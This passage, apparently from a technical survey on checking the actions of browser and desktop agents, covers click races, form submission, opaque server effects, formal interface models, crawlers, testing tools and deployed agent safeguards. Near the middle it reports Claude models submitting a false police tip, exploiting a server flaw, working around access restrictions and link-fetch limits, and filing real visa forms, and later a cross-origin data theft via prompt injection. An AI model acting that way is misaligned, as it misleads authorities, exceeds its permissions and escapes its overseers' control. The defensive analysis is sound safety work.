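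The monitor can also stop an agent needlessly. Many pages constantly refresh advertisements and other widgets, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary alerts. The monitor can also miss changes, because it covers nested frames only if they share the page's origin, and a script can redraw a canvas without altering the page tree.

For desktop agents, Xu tested a different recheck, which compares the pixels around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. The recheck took less than 0.1 seconds and stopped the click in all 180 trials in which an attacker's window appeared. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. But when the attacker altered the page tree without changing any pixels, it stopped only one click in 45, and only because an unrelated animation had changed the screen. Xu assumes an attacker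 who can already run programs on the user's computer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' attacker only needs to control a website that the agent visits.

Comparing screenshots can reveal another program's window, which a monitor inside the page misses, but only the monitor can detect an invisible change to a form. Xu concludes that a desktop agent needs both methods.

### What an atomic click would require

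Rechecking shortens the interval but cannot remove it, because the check and the click are separate commands and the page keeps running between them. Operating systems have the same problem with files. A program may check a file by name, then open a different file because the name has been reassigned in between. Programmers avoid this by opening the file first and checking the open file, or by using a single system call that both checks and acts. Browsers offer external agents no equivalent for clicks.

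Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers. One would briefly freeze part of a page, such as the area around the order button, while the agent's click takes effect. The other would let an agent submit a click with a precondition on, for example, the button's identity, position and selected attributes. The browser would perform the click only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again.

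A click with a precondition would fit the way browsers already work. A browser runs the scripts that share a page one at a time, so it could test the precondition and start dispatching the click with no other script in between. In the earlier example, the page shows $47 while addShipping is queued to add $6. If the browser tested the precondition "total is 47" only when the click's turn came, addShipping would already have raised the total to $53, so the browser would reject the click.

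Agent developers can approximate this today with a script that checks the page and triggers the click in a single step. However, the page can detect that the click came from a script, and browsers restrict what such clicks can do, for example by blocking new windows.

Even a built-in version would protect only what the precondition covers, which can include the total shown on the page but not the amount the shop's server will charge.

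## Forms, servers and effects outside the browser

Suppose the agent has clicked the right "Place order" button. If the button belongs to a form, the browser submits that form by default. The HTML standard gives the procedure as numbered steps, so someone could formalize it much as Brucker and Herzberg formalized the page tree. A checker with such a model could predict which request the browser will send. But code and data on the shop's server determine whether that request charges a card, and neither the agent nor its user can inspect them.

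### The form submission algorithm

Slightly simplified, the browser does the following when a user clicks a submit button:

1. **Validation.** It checks the fields against limits that the page has declared, such as "required" or a maximum value. If a field fails, the browser shows a message and stops. A page can switch this check off for the whole form or for one button.
2. **The submit event.** It dispatches an event named "submit" to the form. If a handler calls preventDefault, the submission ends here.
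3. **The data set.** It goes through the form's controls in order and collects a name and a value from each. It includes hidden fields, but leaves out disabled fields, unticked boxes, controls without a name and every button except the one the user clicked. Before it finishes, it dispatches a second event, "formdata", whose handlers can add, change or remove entries.
4. **Method and address.** It reads the HTTP method and the destination from the form, unless the clicked button has its own, which take priority. If neither gives an address, the browser uses the address of the page itself.
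5. **Navigation.** For a GET request, it puts the data into the address. For a POST request, it puts the data into the body of the request. It then loads the server's reply as a new page, in the same tab or wherever the form specifies.

Page scripts can run in the middle of this procedure, so a model of forms would have to build on the models of events and JavaScript. The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a number field with a declared maximum of 50 contains a purchase total of $47. The field passes validation, and then a submit handler adds $6 for shipping. The browser collects the data after the handler has run and does not validate it again, so it sends 53.

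If a form's submit button is an image, the browser adds the click's coordinates within the image to the data it submits, so two clicks on the same button can produce different requests.

A script can also submit a form without a click by calling the form's submit method, which skips validation and the submit event. A limit that a page declares for a field therefore does not guarantee that the server will receive a value within that limit.

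### Requests that bypass the form

Many pages use only part of this algorithm, or none of it. A typical checkout script cancels the submit event, assembles the order itself and sends it with fetch. The browser doesn't load a new page, and the script decides what to display when the reply arrives. A model of forms would correctly predict that the browser doesn't submit the form, but it would not predict that the script sends the order.

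Other pages send data before the user clicks anything. An email program may save a draft every few seconds, and a shop may record a delivery address as soon as the customer has typed it. Typing on such a page is a state-changing action, meaning one that alters lasting data outside the screen. An agent that fills in a form but doesn't click the last button may already have sent the server everything it entered.

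Some pages keep a connection to the server open through WebSocket. The browser opens the connection with an HTTP request, but the messages that follow have no HTTP method or address of their own. A message might contain only a number and a few letters in a format that the site's developers invented. A checker would need to know that format to tell whether a message places an order or changes the colour scheme.

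A request can also be sent long after the click that caused it. Scripts can store an action while the device is offline and send it later, and in some browsers a service worker can send it after the user has closed the page. Scripts can also send a last message as the user leaves. A checker that attributes each request to the latest click would sometimes pick the wrong click.

### When the label, the markup and the request disagree

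People judge what a button does mostly from its label, but the label doesn't determine what the browser does when the button is clicked. In HTML, a button inside a form submits the form by default, so a button labelled "Show details" in an order form will submit the order if the developer forgot to give it another type and no script intervenes. A working "Place order" control may be plain text with a click handler, which the markup does not identify as a button. A button can also have its own destination, so two buttons labelled "Save" and "Delete" may submit the same form, with the same fields, to different addresses.

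An agent that reads the accessibility tree gets a control's role from the markup and its name usually from the label. It learns nothing about the request the control triggers. On most sites the role, name and request agree, because customers would complain otherwise, so an agent that trusts labels will usually be right. But a proof cannot assume that every developer keeps them consistent, and an attacker who controls a page can choose any label.

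### What happens on the server

When the shop's server receives the order, it typically identifies the customer from a cookie, looks up the basket, checks the stock, calculates shipping and tax, asks a payment company to charge the card and records the order. It may then send instructions to a warehouse and an email to the customer.

A careful shop's server recalculates the total from its own records instead of using the total in the request, because customers can edit anything their browser sends and could otherwise set their own prices. The request may therefore contain only a basket number. This makes the check harder on well-built sites, because a basket number doesn't show how much the customer will be charged.

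No improvement to the browser model can solve this. The full state is s = (b, v), where b is everything in the browser and v is everything on the server. Two servers, v₁ and v₂, could have sent exactly the same pages and replies so far, but v₁ will charge $47 for the order and v₂ will charge $53. Even if the agent's observation o includes every detail of b, both (b, v₁) and (b, v₂) belong to C(o), the set of states consistent with o. A sound check therefore has to refuse the click unless it has other evidence about v.

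Published server code would help only partly. The checker would also need the shop's current data and evidence that the shop runs the code it published. The payment company and the warehouse also run their own code on their own servers.

Protocol proofs, such as those made with WebSpi and the Web Infrastructure Model, avoid the problem because researchers model honest servers by hand and let dishonest ones do anything. An ordinary shop fits neither description, because a checker that treats it as dishonest refuses every order, while treating it as honest requires someone to describe what honest behaviour means for that particular shop.

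Users can sometimes move the rule somewhere it can be enforced. For example, a prepaid card with $50 on it stops a $53 charge without any model of the shop. But few actions have such a simple limit, and nothing comparable stops an email from going to the wrong person.

### Why GET requests are not always safe

The HTTP standard classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning the client asks only to read something and does not expect to change anything on the server. This suggests a simple rule in which an agent may send any GET request without a check, and all other requests are checked.

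The rule is unsound because safety here is a convention. When a GET request arrives, the server runs whatever code its developers wrote, and nothing in the protocol stops that code from deleting a record. The standard includes this caveat and mainly establishes that the client is not responsible, since it did not ask for the deletion. The standard also requires developers to disable harmful actions for safe methods, but not all developers do. In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which fetched links in advance so that pages would load faster. On some sites the "delete" buttons were ordinary links, so the program deleted users' data by following them.

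Links that confirm an email address or cancel a subscription also often use GET requests. An agent that opens every link in a message to read the linked pages may trigger several of these actions.

The rule also fails in the other direction, because many POST requests change nothing. Some sites use POST for searches with many filters. Others send all reads and writes as POST requests to one address and distinguish them in the request body. A check that refused every POST request would make an agent useless on those sites.

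### Duplicates and effects that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The server may never have received the order, or it may have processed it and the reply was lost. The browser's state is the same in both cases, so the agent risks a duplicate order if it tries again and no order if it gives up.

The HTTP standard defines a method as idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one. PUT and DELETE are idempotent but POST is not, so under the standard clients should not automatically repeat a POST request unless they have some way of knowing that it is harmless. Browsers usually ask the user before resending a form, but an agent can answer that prompt itself, or click the button again because the page seems slow. Some payment services let the sender attach a unique key to each order and ignore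 a second request with the same key. This works well, but the shop has to build it, and the agent usually cannot tell whether the shop has done so.

Duplicate orders also expose a weakness in the example rule. The condition φ requires that the agent has placed no order above $50, so two orders of $47 satisfy it even though the customer has spent $94. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate repetition and limit the total spent, and the model then has to record every earlier order, including those whose replies never arrived.

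Mistakes matter less if someone can reverse them. In the transition system, an action is reversible if, from every state it can lead to, some sequence of available actions restores everything the user cares about. Opening a menu is usually reversible. Placing an order may be reversible for an hour, until the warehouse ships it, and that deadline is another fact stored on the server. Sending an email is never reversible once someone has read it. A checker that was strict only about irreversible actions would be much easier to use, but it would first have to identify them, and "Undo" buttons are as unreliable as other labels.

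### A false tip to the police

In a 2026 incident, a Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, although the form apparently worked as intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes this and three other kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The other three were exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages.

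The best-known case began on July 18. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and filled in a form about a real unsolved killing. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and gave the street named on the page as the location. Anthropic noted that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

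Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions, which forbade the model to log in to sites or register on them, give out personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

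Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had "minimal real-world impact". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, which now requires AI companies to disclose such incidents. The company also began changing its training and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

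The tip had little impact partly because of luck. A spam filter outside the browser, which the model could not inspect, determined whether detectives spent time on it. The same request to a site with a different filter could have led someone to interview residents of that street.

### What a checker would have needed to know

A perfect browser model could have predicted every character of the request that carried the tip. To flag the request, a checker would also have needed facts about technical effects and about what the message meant to people.

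| Fact | Type | Where a checker might find it |
|---|---|---|
| The click sends the text to another machine | Technical | The page's markup and scripts |
| The site is live and not a practice copy | Technical | The address, compared with a list of test sites |
| The server stores the text or forwards it to detectives | Technical | The server's code and settings |
| The recipient is a police force investigating a real killing | Social | The text of the page |
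| The recipient will treat the message as a witness's statement | Social | General knowledge |
| The statement is false | Social | The agent's own history, since it had witnessed nothing |

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live site in May and August 2026, after practice environments had failed to load. A checker with a list of approved test addresses could have stopped those submissions without any information about visas.

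The police tip is a harder case because the instruction that came closest to forbidding it used the word "destructive". Checking that rule formally requires defining the word as a condition on states. An obvious definition is that an action is destructive if it deletes or damages existing data. The tip only added a record, so it would have passed this check even with an exact model of the browser and the server. It was harmful because its claim was false and because of who was likely to read it.

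Most people who read the page and the message would see the problem at once, and a language model reviewing the message might see it too. However, that would be a judgement about meaning, and no one has a formal definition of a misleading statement that a program could apply to any web form.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. The tip does not fit this description well, because the instructions allowed form submissions and the model had no restriction to work around. Training a model to stop at obstacles might not have prevented the tip.

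A ban on all form submissions would have prevented it without requiring any understanding of police work. But the ban would also have blocked ordinary searches, since a search box is usually a form, and a script could still have sent data by other means. Cutting off live internet access blocks those means too, and Anthropic can enforce this at the network without modelling any website. However, its internal evaluations can then no longer show how Claude behaves on real sites.

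## Models of desktop, mobile and web interfaces built one application at a time

General models of the browser leave out what a particular application does, such as how much a shop charges or where a police site sends a tip. Researchers have modeled these details for individual applications, and in some cases they proved useful facts about them. Some wrote a model by hand from a device's manual or code. Others wrote programs that extract a model by operating the software and recording which screen follows which action. Neither approach gives an agent what it needs on unfamiliar software, because a hand-written model covers one product and an extracted model usually lacks some of the software's transitions.

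### A surprise in the cockpit

Much of the work on hand-written interface models concerns cockpits and medical devices, where a misunderstood control can be fatal. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident from a NASA flight-simulator study. The crew set the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Shortly before the aircraft reached that altitude, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after the captain intervened.

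Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its altitude. The other records whether "capture", the function that ends the climb at the chosen altitude, is armed. A third variable represents what a pilot might reasonably believe, namely that capture stays on until the aircraft arrives. The autopilot and the pilot's belief agree if this invariant holds:

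*The pilot expects capture if and only if capture is armed or the pitch mode is "altitude capture".*

Rushby then used Murφ, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to look for a violation, and it found one. Three steps are enough to produce the surprise:

| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
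| The aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
| The pilot adjusts the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the last row, nothing will stop the climb, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to level off. An agent could make the same kind of mistake if an application changed modes without an obvious change on the screen.

Rushby had "no idea" whether the model matched the real autopilot. This mattered little because the aim was to find possible surprises that engineers could then look for in the aircraft. A proof of safety would be valid only if the model matched the autopilot.

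### A proof about an infusion pump

*Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) checks a commercial infusion pump, which delivers medication into a patient's vein, against draft safety requirements from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One requirement is that nobody can clear the pump's settings without confirming. On this pump, a nurse clears them by switching the pump off and on again, then pressing one key to confirm when the display shows "clear setup".

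The researchers did not have the pump's code, so they built the model by hand from manuals, simulations and the pump itself. Its state includes the text on the display, the current function of each key, and settings such as v, the volume to be infused. In simplified form, the property is:

*If the pump is on but not infusing, and v = x with x ≠ 0, then v is still x after the clearing step. If the nurse then confirms, v becomes 0. If the nurse declines, v is still x.*

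The proof assistant PVS proved this automatically. The proof covers every value of x, which pressing keys on a real pump could not do. To test the model, the researchers compared its behaviour with the pump's, with help from expert users, and found that the two differed only in exact timings.

The pump failed some other requirements. A single key press should not change a setting, but it could change the infusion rate unless the nurse had locked the rate. Pressing "up" and then "down" should restore the original number, but 99.9 went up to 100 and then down to 99, because the keys moved in steps of 0.1 below 100 and in steps of 1 from 100 upward. The manufacturer fixed this in later versions of the software, so a model of the old version would predict the wrong number for those versions.

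In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) translated about 2,000 lines of a pump's code into PVS by hand. They found that the pump ignored the decimal point once the number being entered had reached 100, so if a nurse keyed in 100.1, it registered 1001 and gave no warning. They confirmed the fault on the pump itself and found similar faults in another manufacturer's product. An agent that pressed the right keys without checking the display afterward would have programmed ten times the intended value.

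### Why hand-written models do not transfer

These proofs take considerable work, even though they depend on a small, stable interface with a fixed set of keys. In *Formal Development of Multi-Purpose Interactive Application (MPIA) for ARINC 661*, Singh, Aït-Ameur and colleagues (2020) modelled a cockpit application with three tabs, for weather radar, collision avoidance and air conditioning. The radar tab alone needed 13 kinds of event and eight safety properties, including that exactly one radar mode is selected at any time.

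Singh and colleagues wrote the model in a language for describing interfaces, then translated it into one form for proofs and into a Petri net for simulation. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, and the tokens' positions determine which actions can happen next. It suits interfaces where several things happen in parallel.

Even with a shared standard, someone has to model each application. ARINC 661 standardizes cockpit displays in aircraft such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787, but according to the abstract of *Interactive Cockpits Applications*, it specifies very little about how the buttons and other elements behave.

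Parts of a model can sometimes be reused. Harrison and colleagues modeled the pumping mechanism separately from the interface and reused it in a model of another manufacturer's pump. Many web shops run on a common platform such as Shopify, so a model of the platform's checkout might cover thousands of shops, apart from the shipping rules and extensions that each shop adds.

Progress on medical devices has been slow, however. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025), a master's dissertation about a single syringe pump, identifies two obstacles to wider adoption: some manufacturers keep their designs secret, and few people have implemented the existing generic pump models. Even if an AI system wrote the model, someone would have to test it against the product, which for "Place order" on a live shopping site would mean placing orders.

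### Extracting a graph from three screens

Instead of writing a model, one can run a program that explores the software and draws a graph of what it finds. Suppose a shop has three screens, called Basket, Checkout and Order placed. A crawler, a program that explores a site automatically, could proceed as follows on a test copy:

1. It opens Basket, records it as a node and finds one button, "Check out".
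2. It clicks "Check out" and sees a new screen. It adds the node Checkout and an edge from Basket to Checkout, labelled with the click.
3. Checkout has two buttons, "Back" and "Place order". It clicks "Back", recognizes Basket and adds an edge to it.
4. It returns to Checkout, clicks "Place order" and adds the node Order placed with an edge leading to it.
5. It clicks "Continue shopping", arrives at Basket again and adds the last edge. No untried buttons remain, so it stops.

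The resulting graph has three nodes and four edges. Researchers have developed several kinds of graph, which differ in what the nodes represent and how a program obtains them.

| Graph | Software | Nodes | An edge means | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-flow graph | Desktop programs | Actions, such as "Check out" | The user can perform the second action right after the first | Opening the program's windows one by one |
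| Window transition graph | Android apps | Screens, menus and dialogs | An action opens or closes a window | Analysing the app's code without running it |
| State-flow or navigation graph | Web applications | States of a page | An action leads from one state to another | Crawling the running application |

Atif Memon and colleagues introduced event-flow graphs in the early 2000s to generate tests. In the example, the graph would have an edge from "Check out" to "Place order", but not from "Back" to "Place order", because the user must first click "Check out" again. A window transition graph also has to account for the order in which windows opened, since the Android "Back" button returns to an earlier one. These graphs don't normally record what an action does to data on a server.

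### How much crawlers find

Real pages are harder to explore because a crawler may not recognize what it can click. Crawljax, an influential crawler that builds state-flow graphs, fires events only on a limited set of elements such as buttons and links. In *jÄk*, Pellegrino, Tschürtz and colleagues wrapped the browser functions that scripts use to register event handlers, so that each registration is also reported. Their crawler can therefore find a handler on any element, including plain text.

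The web crawler jÄk passed 89 percent of 45 small tests in which a script creates or uses a web address that the crawler has to find. Crawljax passed 20 percent, and the best of the other tools passed 44 percent. On 13 popular web applications, jÄk covered on average 86 percent more than the other tools, measured by the addresses found. These are large improvements, but nobody knows how many addresses in those applications every tool missed.

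Some of jÄk's failures came from its simplified model of events. It fires an event directly on the element that has the handler. In a browser, a user may instead click a button inside that element, and the event then bubbles up to it. Some handlers check which element the user clicked, so under jÄk they did nothing or crashed. As a result, jÄk missed a URL in the content management system ModX that contained a known security flaw.

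jÄk also blocks messages to the server while it fires events, to avoid side effects. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the crawler does not see how the page would have changed after the server's reply. It puts the address in a list and visits it separately later.

### Why a missing edge invalidates a proof

Suppose the shop lets customers turn on "express checkout", which makes the "Check out" button place the order immediately. The crawler's test account had this option off, so the graph has no edge from Basket to Order placed. A checker using the graph would classify "Check out" as a click that never places an order and would approve it for every customer. Refusing actions that the graph does not cover would not help, because the graph has an edge for "Check out" but it leads to the wrong screen for customers who have express checkout on.

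Hidden conditions of this kind are common. In *SymJS*, Li, Andreasen and Ghosh describe a shopping cart whose purchase button does nothing until the customer has added an item. A program that tries the button only on a fresh page would record it as having no effect. Their tool tracks which variables each event handler reads and changes, so it can work out that it should add an item first. It also uses symbolic execution to find text for the name and card fields that makes the code take each of its branches.

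On a set of web applications, this method ran 90.8 percent of the lines of code, compared with 76 percent for random testing. The gain is useful for finding bugs, but a proof would also have to cover the remaining 9.2 percent, which could contain the handler that places an order. Even running every line would not be enough for a proof, because the same line may add $3 to the total for one customer and $6 for another.

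Researchers build window transition graphs by analysing an app's code without running it, which can add transitions that never happen. As with web scripts, this analysis can also miss transitions that depend on a server's reply or on code the app loads while running.

### When two screens count as the same state

In the last step of the three-screen example, the crawler recognized the Basket screen, even though the basket had contained an item at the start and was now empty. The crawler's designer has to decide whether these are one state or two, which is known as the state-abstraction problem.

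If every difference counts, a page with a clock is in a new state every second, and the crawler never finishes. If too few differences count, the crawler merges screens on which the same button has different effects. jÄk treats two pages as the same state if they have the same address, ignoring the values of its parameters, and are sufficiently similar. Let E be the set of events for which a page has handlers, L its set of links and F its set of forms. The similarity of pages p and q is:

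*s(p, q) = (|Eₚ ∩ E_q| + |Lₚ ∩ L_q| + |Fₚ ∩ F_q|) / (|Eₚ ∪ E_q| + |Lₚ ∪ L_q| + |Fₚ ∪ F_q|)*

The similarity of two pages is the number of items they share divided by the number of items that appear on either page. Pellegrino and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 0.8 worked best.

Suppose a checkout page has four events, five links and one form. When the customer accepts the terms, a script adds a click handler to "Place order", and nothing else changes. The two versions of the page share 10 of 11 items, so their similarity is about 0.91 and jÄk merges them, although only one can place an order. If the total appears only as text, versions showing $47 and $53 have a similarity of 1.

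A model that merges pages into states would still be sound if each state kept every transition of every page in it, but a crawler visits only some of those pages. Once a group reaches a set number of pages, the crawler jÄk discards any further pages in that group, even if their buttons behave differently.

The right abstraction also depends on the rule being checked. Harrison and colleagues first allowed only the whole numbers from 0 to 7 for the pump's settings. That model was enough to check how the pump moves between modes but not how it handles typed numbers, so they built a second, more detailed one. Similarly, a graph for the $50 rule has to distinguish totals, while a graph for a rule about who receives an email can ignore them. If a crawler runs before anyone has stated a rule, there is no way to tell which differences will matter.

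One alternative is to have developers declare an app's states, as VeriSafe Agent does for mobile apps, and another is to train a model that predicts the next screen.

### Testing a running interface against a rule

Testers can also check a running application against a precise rule without modelling the application. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) does this for web applications. The paper argues that a complete model of a business application with many intricate rules tends to become as complex as the application. Quickstrom users instead specify only the behaviour that matters and list the available actions. The tool then performs hundreds of randomly chosen actions and checks what the page displays.

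The rules use linear temporal logic, which describes how a system's state changes over time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula □ ◇ menuEnabled, for example, means that the menu is never disabled forever. A test cannot establish this, because the menu might come back just after the test ends. O'Connor and Wickström therefore attach numbers to the symbols:

*□₁₀₀ ◇₅ menuEnabled*

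Quickstrom now has to check at least 100 states, and each time the menu is disabled it must check at least five states before giving up. The answer is "definitely" true or false if the observed states prove it, and "presumably" true or false otherwise. If the rule is that no order exceeds $50, one $53 order makes the answer definitely false, while a thousand orders within the limit make it only presumably true.

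Quickstrom was tested on 43 versions of TodoMVC, a to-do list that developers have built in many programming frameworks so that people can compare the frameworks. The tests used a formal specification of about 300 lines, based on the app's official description. Twenty versions failed, including all three written in plain JavaScript as reference examples. In one version, a user could delete an item by erasing its text, but clicking "Toggle all" brought the item back.

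These results are good evidence that random testing against a formal rule finds bugs that manual testing misses. However, the test often missed the more complicated faults when the number attached to "always" was 50. At the default of 100, it found most faults reliably, and a passing test took about 42 seconds. Raising the number further exposed a few more. Quickstrom also cannot express rules that compare several runs, such as a rule that private data must never influence what another site receives.

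Quickstrom drops an action if the page has changed since it chose that action, which would be useful to agents too. The part that chooses actions and the part that performs them each count the states observed so far, and Quickstrom detects a change when the counts differ. This check is a simple version of the click with a precondition that Jiang and colleagues proposed for browsers.

Wickström has since started a successor, Bombadil, at the software-testing company Antithesis. Wickström (2026) explains in *There and Back Again* that the earlier tool's special-purpose languages put developers off, so Bombadil lets them write rules in TypeScript, a widely used variant of JavaScript. One example rule requires every error message to disappear within five seconds. Bombadil explores applications automatically mainly because hand-written browser tests cover only "very small parts of the state space",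 according to Antithesis' *Bombadil manual*.

Developers can also run Bombadil inside Antithesis's system, which can repeat a failed test exactly and include the server in the test. An online shop could use this to test its whole checkout, from the click to the recorded order, but an agent's user could not, because they don't have a copy of the server.

Bombadil models a Chrome tab with a hand-written state machine, which was itself missing a transition. In *How Antithesis Found and Explained a Bombadil Race Condition* (2026), Wickström reports that the tool crashed because a message confirming that the browser had accepted a click on "Filters" arrived in a state where the model had no matching transition. The crash exposed the gap, whereas a checker that treated the missing transition as impossible would have kept running.

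### Desktop programs

Desktop software is harder to model than the web in one respect, because it has no common equivalent of the DOM. Web pages all use the same kinds of element and the same event procedure, whereas desktop developers choose among many toolkits, each with its own objects and events, and some programs draw their own controls. A model of how buttons work in one toolkit may be wrong for another program on the same computer. Accessibility data partly substitutes for the DOM, but its quality varies between programs.

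Testing tools can adapt to this more easily than proofs can. O'Connor and Wickström point out that only one part of Quickstrom depends on the browser, and suggest writing versions of that part for GTK and Qt, two common desktop toolkits. In *The Bombadil Terminal Experiment* (2026), Wickström describes extending Bombadil to programs that run in a text terminal. The tool reads the characters and styles in each cell of the screen, so it needs no information about how the program built its interface.

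Some desktop programs are easier in another respect. A spreadsheet program saves its work in a file with a documented format, and many such programs also accept commands from scripts. A command to set cell B4 to 47 specifies the cell and its new value, which a click at (600, 400) does not. If the user allows an agent to change only column B, a checker can enforce that rule without a model of the program's menus or windows. It runs the command on a copy of the file, compares the two versions and rejects the result if any other column differs.

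This works because the file contains everything the rule is about. For local documents, the checker can try an action and inspect the result before the user's own file changes, which is not possible with an online shop. The method would not work for a spreadsheet that sends an email whenever someone edits it, or for a desktop program that is only a front end to a company's server.

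## The checks that deployed browser agents use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell browser agents that act on live websites. The companies rely on several simpler checks rather than proving that a click is safe before the agent makes it. Some checks restrict which sites or accounts an agent can reach, and others have a second AI model or the user review the proposed action. Test results suggest that these checks make harm considerably rarer. But only the restrictions on sites and accounts come close to a guarantee, and they don't cover what a click does on a site where the agent has permission to act.

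### Three products in 2026

Google's auto browse agent works in the user's own Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out its safeguards shortly before release, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described them again in August 2026. Claude in Chrome is an extension for the same browser, and Anthropic documents it in *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives its rules.

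| | Auto browse (Google) | Cloud browser (OpenAI) | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task | The agent asks before using a new site, unless the user loosens this setting; users can allow or block single sites | Users approve sites; organizations can set allowlists and blocklists; Anthropic blocks some categories |
| Reviewing models | One model compares each action with the user's goal; another looks for prompt injection | A model checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing | One classifier screens incoming content; another screens actions |
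| Confirmations | Sensitive sites, sign-ins with saved passwords, purchases, messages | Bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse | Downloads, sensitive data, granting authorizations; every action in manual mode |
| Purchases | The agent pauses for approval or lets the user finish | The agent asks first | Prohibited |
| Accounts | The user's own logged-in accounts | Separate sign-ins, which last until they expire | The user's own accounts; Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile |

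OpenAI withdrew its earlier web agent in 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to the cloud browser. In July, OpenAI told users to keep cloud browser tasks to public sites that required no sign-in or payment. By November, the agent could work in signed-in accounts and make payments that the user had confirmed. The July limit was crude but could be applied without judging what a click meant, whereas the confirmations that have partly replaced it depend on that judgement.

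### Limits on sites

Despite the formal work behind it, the same-origin policy does not restrict what an agent carries from one site to another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers examined products from seven vendors and stole data across origins through the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. They also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same attack, apart from a successful prompt injection.

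Google gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. If a user asks it to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket on a grocer's site, the recipe site can be read-only and the grocer's site writable, while the user's bank is in neither set. Chrome also withholds from the model any frame whose origin is in neither set, which removes most advertisements. Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the writable set.

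Chrome enforces such a list deterministically, by comparing addresses with its entries. To fill the list, it uses a variant of Google's reviewing model, which judges whether each new origin the agent tries to visit is relevant to the task. The model is not given untrusted page content, so an attacker cannot prompt it directly, but it can still be wrong. An administrator who writes an allowlist by hand removes that source of error. For example, in organizations that have enabled protections for US health data, Anthropic keeps Claude from opening any site until an owner of the account allows specific sites or changes the default.

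Blocklists are weaker because someone has to think of every bad site. Anthropic blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and asks users to report sites it has missed.

The agent can place the $50 order only if the shop is on the writable list. The list then also permits a $47 order, a $53 order or a cancellation, because all three go to the same origin. If the list is right and Chrome enforces it correctly, it guarantees that an agent misled by a product review cannot spend money at an unrelated shop.

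Whole-site permission can also be too broad when an agent only needs to read. An agent looking for an invoice in a web-based email account may have to click on messages, which requires write permission for the email site. That permission also lets the agent send mail.

### A narrower rule about addresses

One deterministic check is meant specifically to stop agents from leaking private data through the addresses they load. An attacker may try to make an agent load an address that contains such data, for example a name or an account number, so that the attacker's server receives it in the request. OpenAI keeps an index of public addresses, which a crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the software looks for it in the index. If it isn't there, the agent tries another website or the user sees a warning.

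The check works because an address that the agent has composed from private data is unlikely to be public already. It does not require anyone to decide whether the site is trustworthy or the page malicious. Google applies a similar test to addresses that its model generates. Neither test checks the price of an order or the data that the agent types into a form.

### Limits on accounts

A more drastic restriction keeps the agent out of the user's accounts. In June 2026, OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in which the Atlas agent could not use existing cookies. An agent in that mode cannot charge a card saved in the user's shop account, whatever it clicks. This is one of the few guarantees in this section that require no information about the page.

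The guarantee also covers only accounts, so a logged-out agent can still fill in a public form, such as the one on the Philadelphia police site. A logged-out agent also can't do many of the tasks people want, including most shopping, because they need an account.

The cloud browser starts without any of the user's cookies or saved passwords, so the user signs in to each site separately. Each sign-in then persists for later tasks until it expires. If a user signs in to a shop on Monday to track a parcel, a different task on Thursday may have access to the card saved in that account.

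All three companies also keep passwords away from the model. The user of the cloud browser types them into a secure form, and Chrome can fill them in from Google's password manager. This matters because a stolen password also works outside the agent's session. Once signed in, though, the agent can place orders without knowing the password.

### Models that review each action

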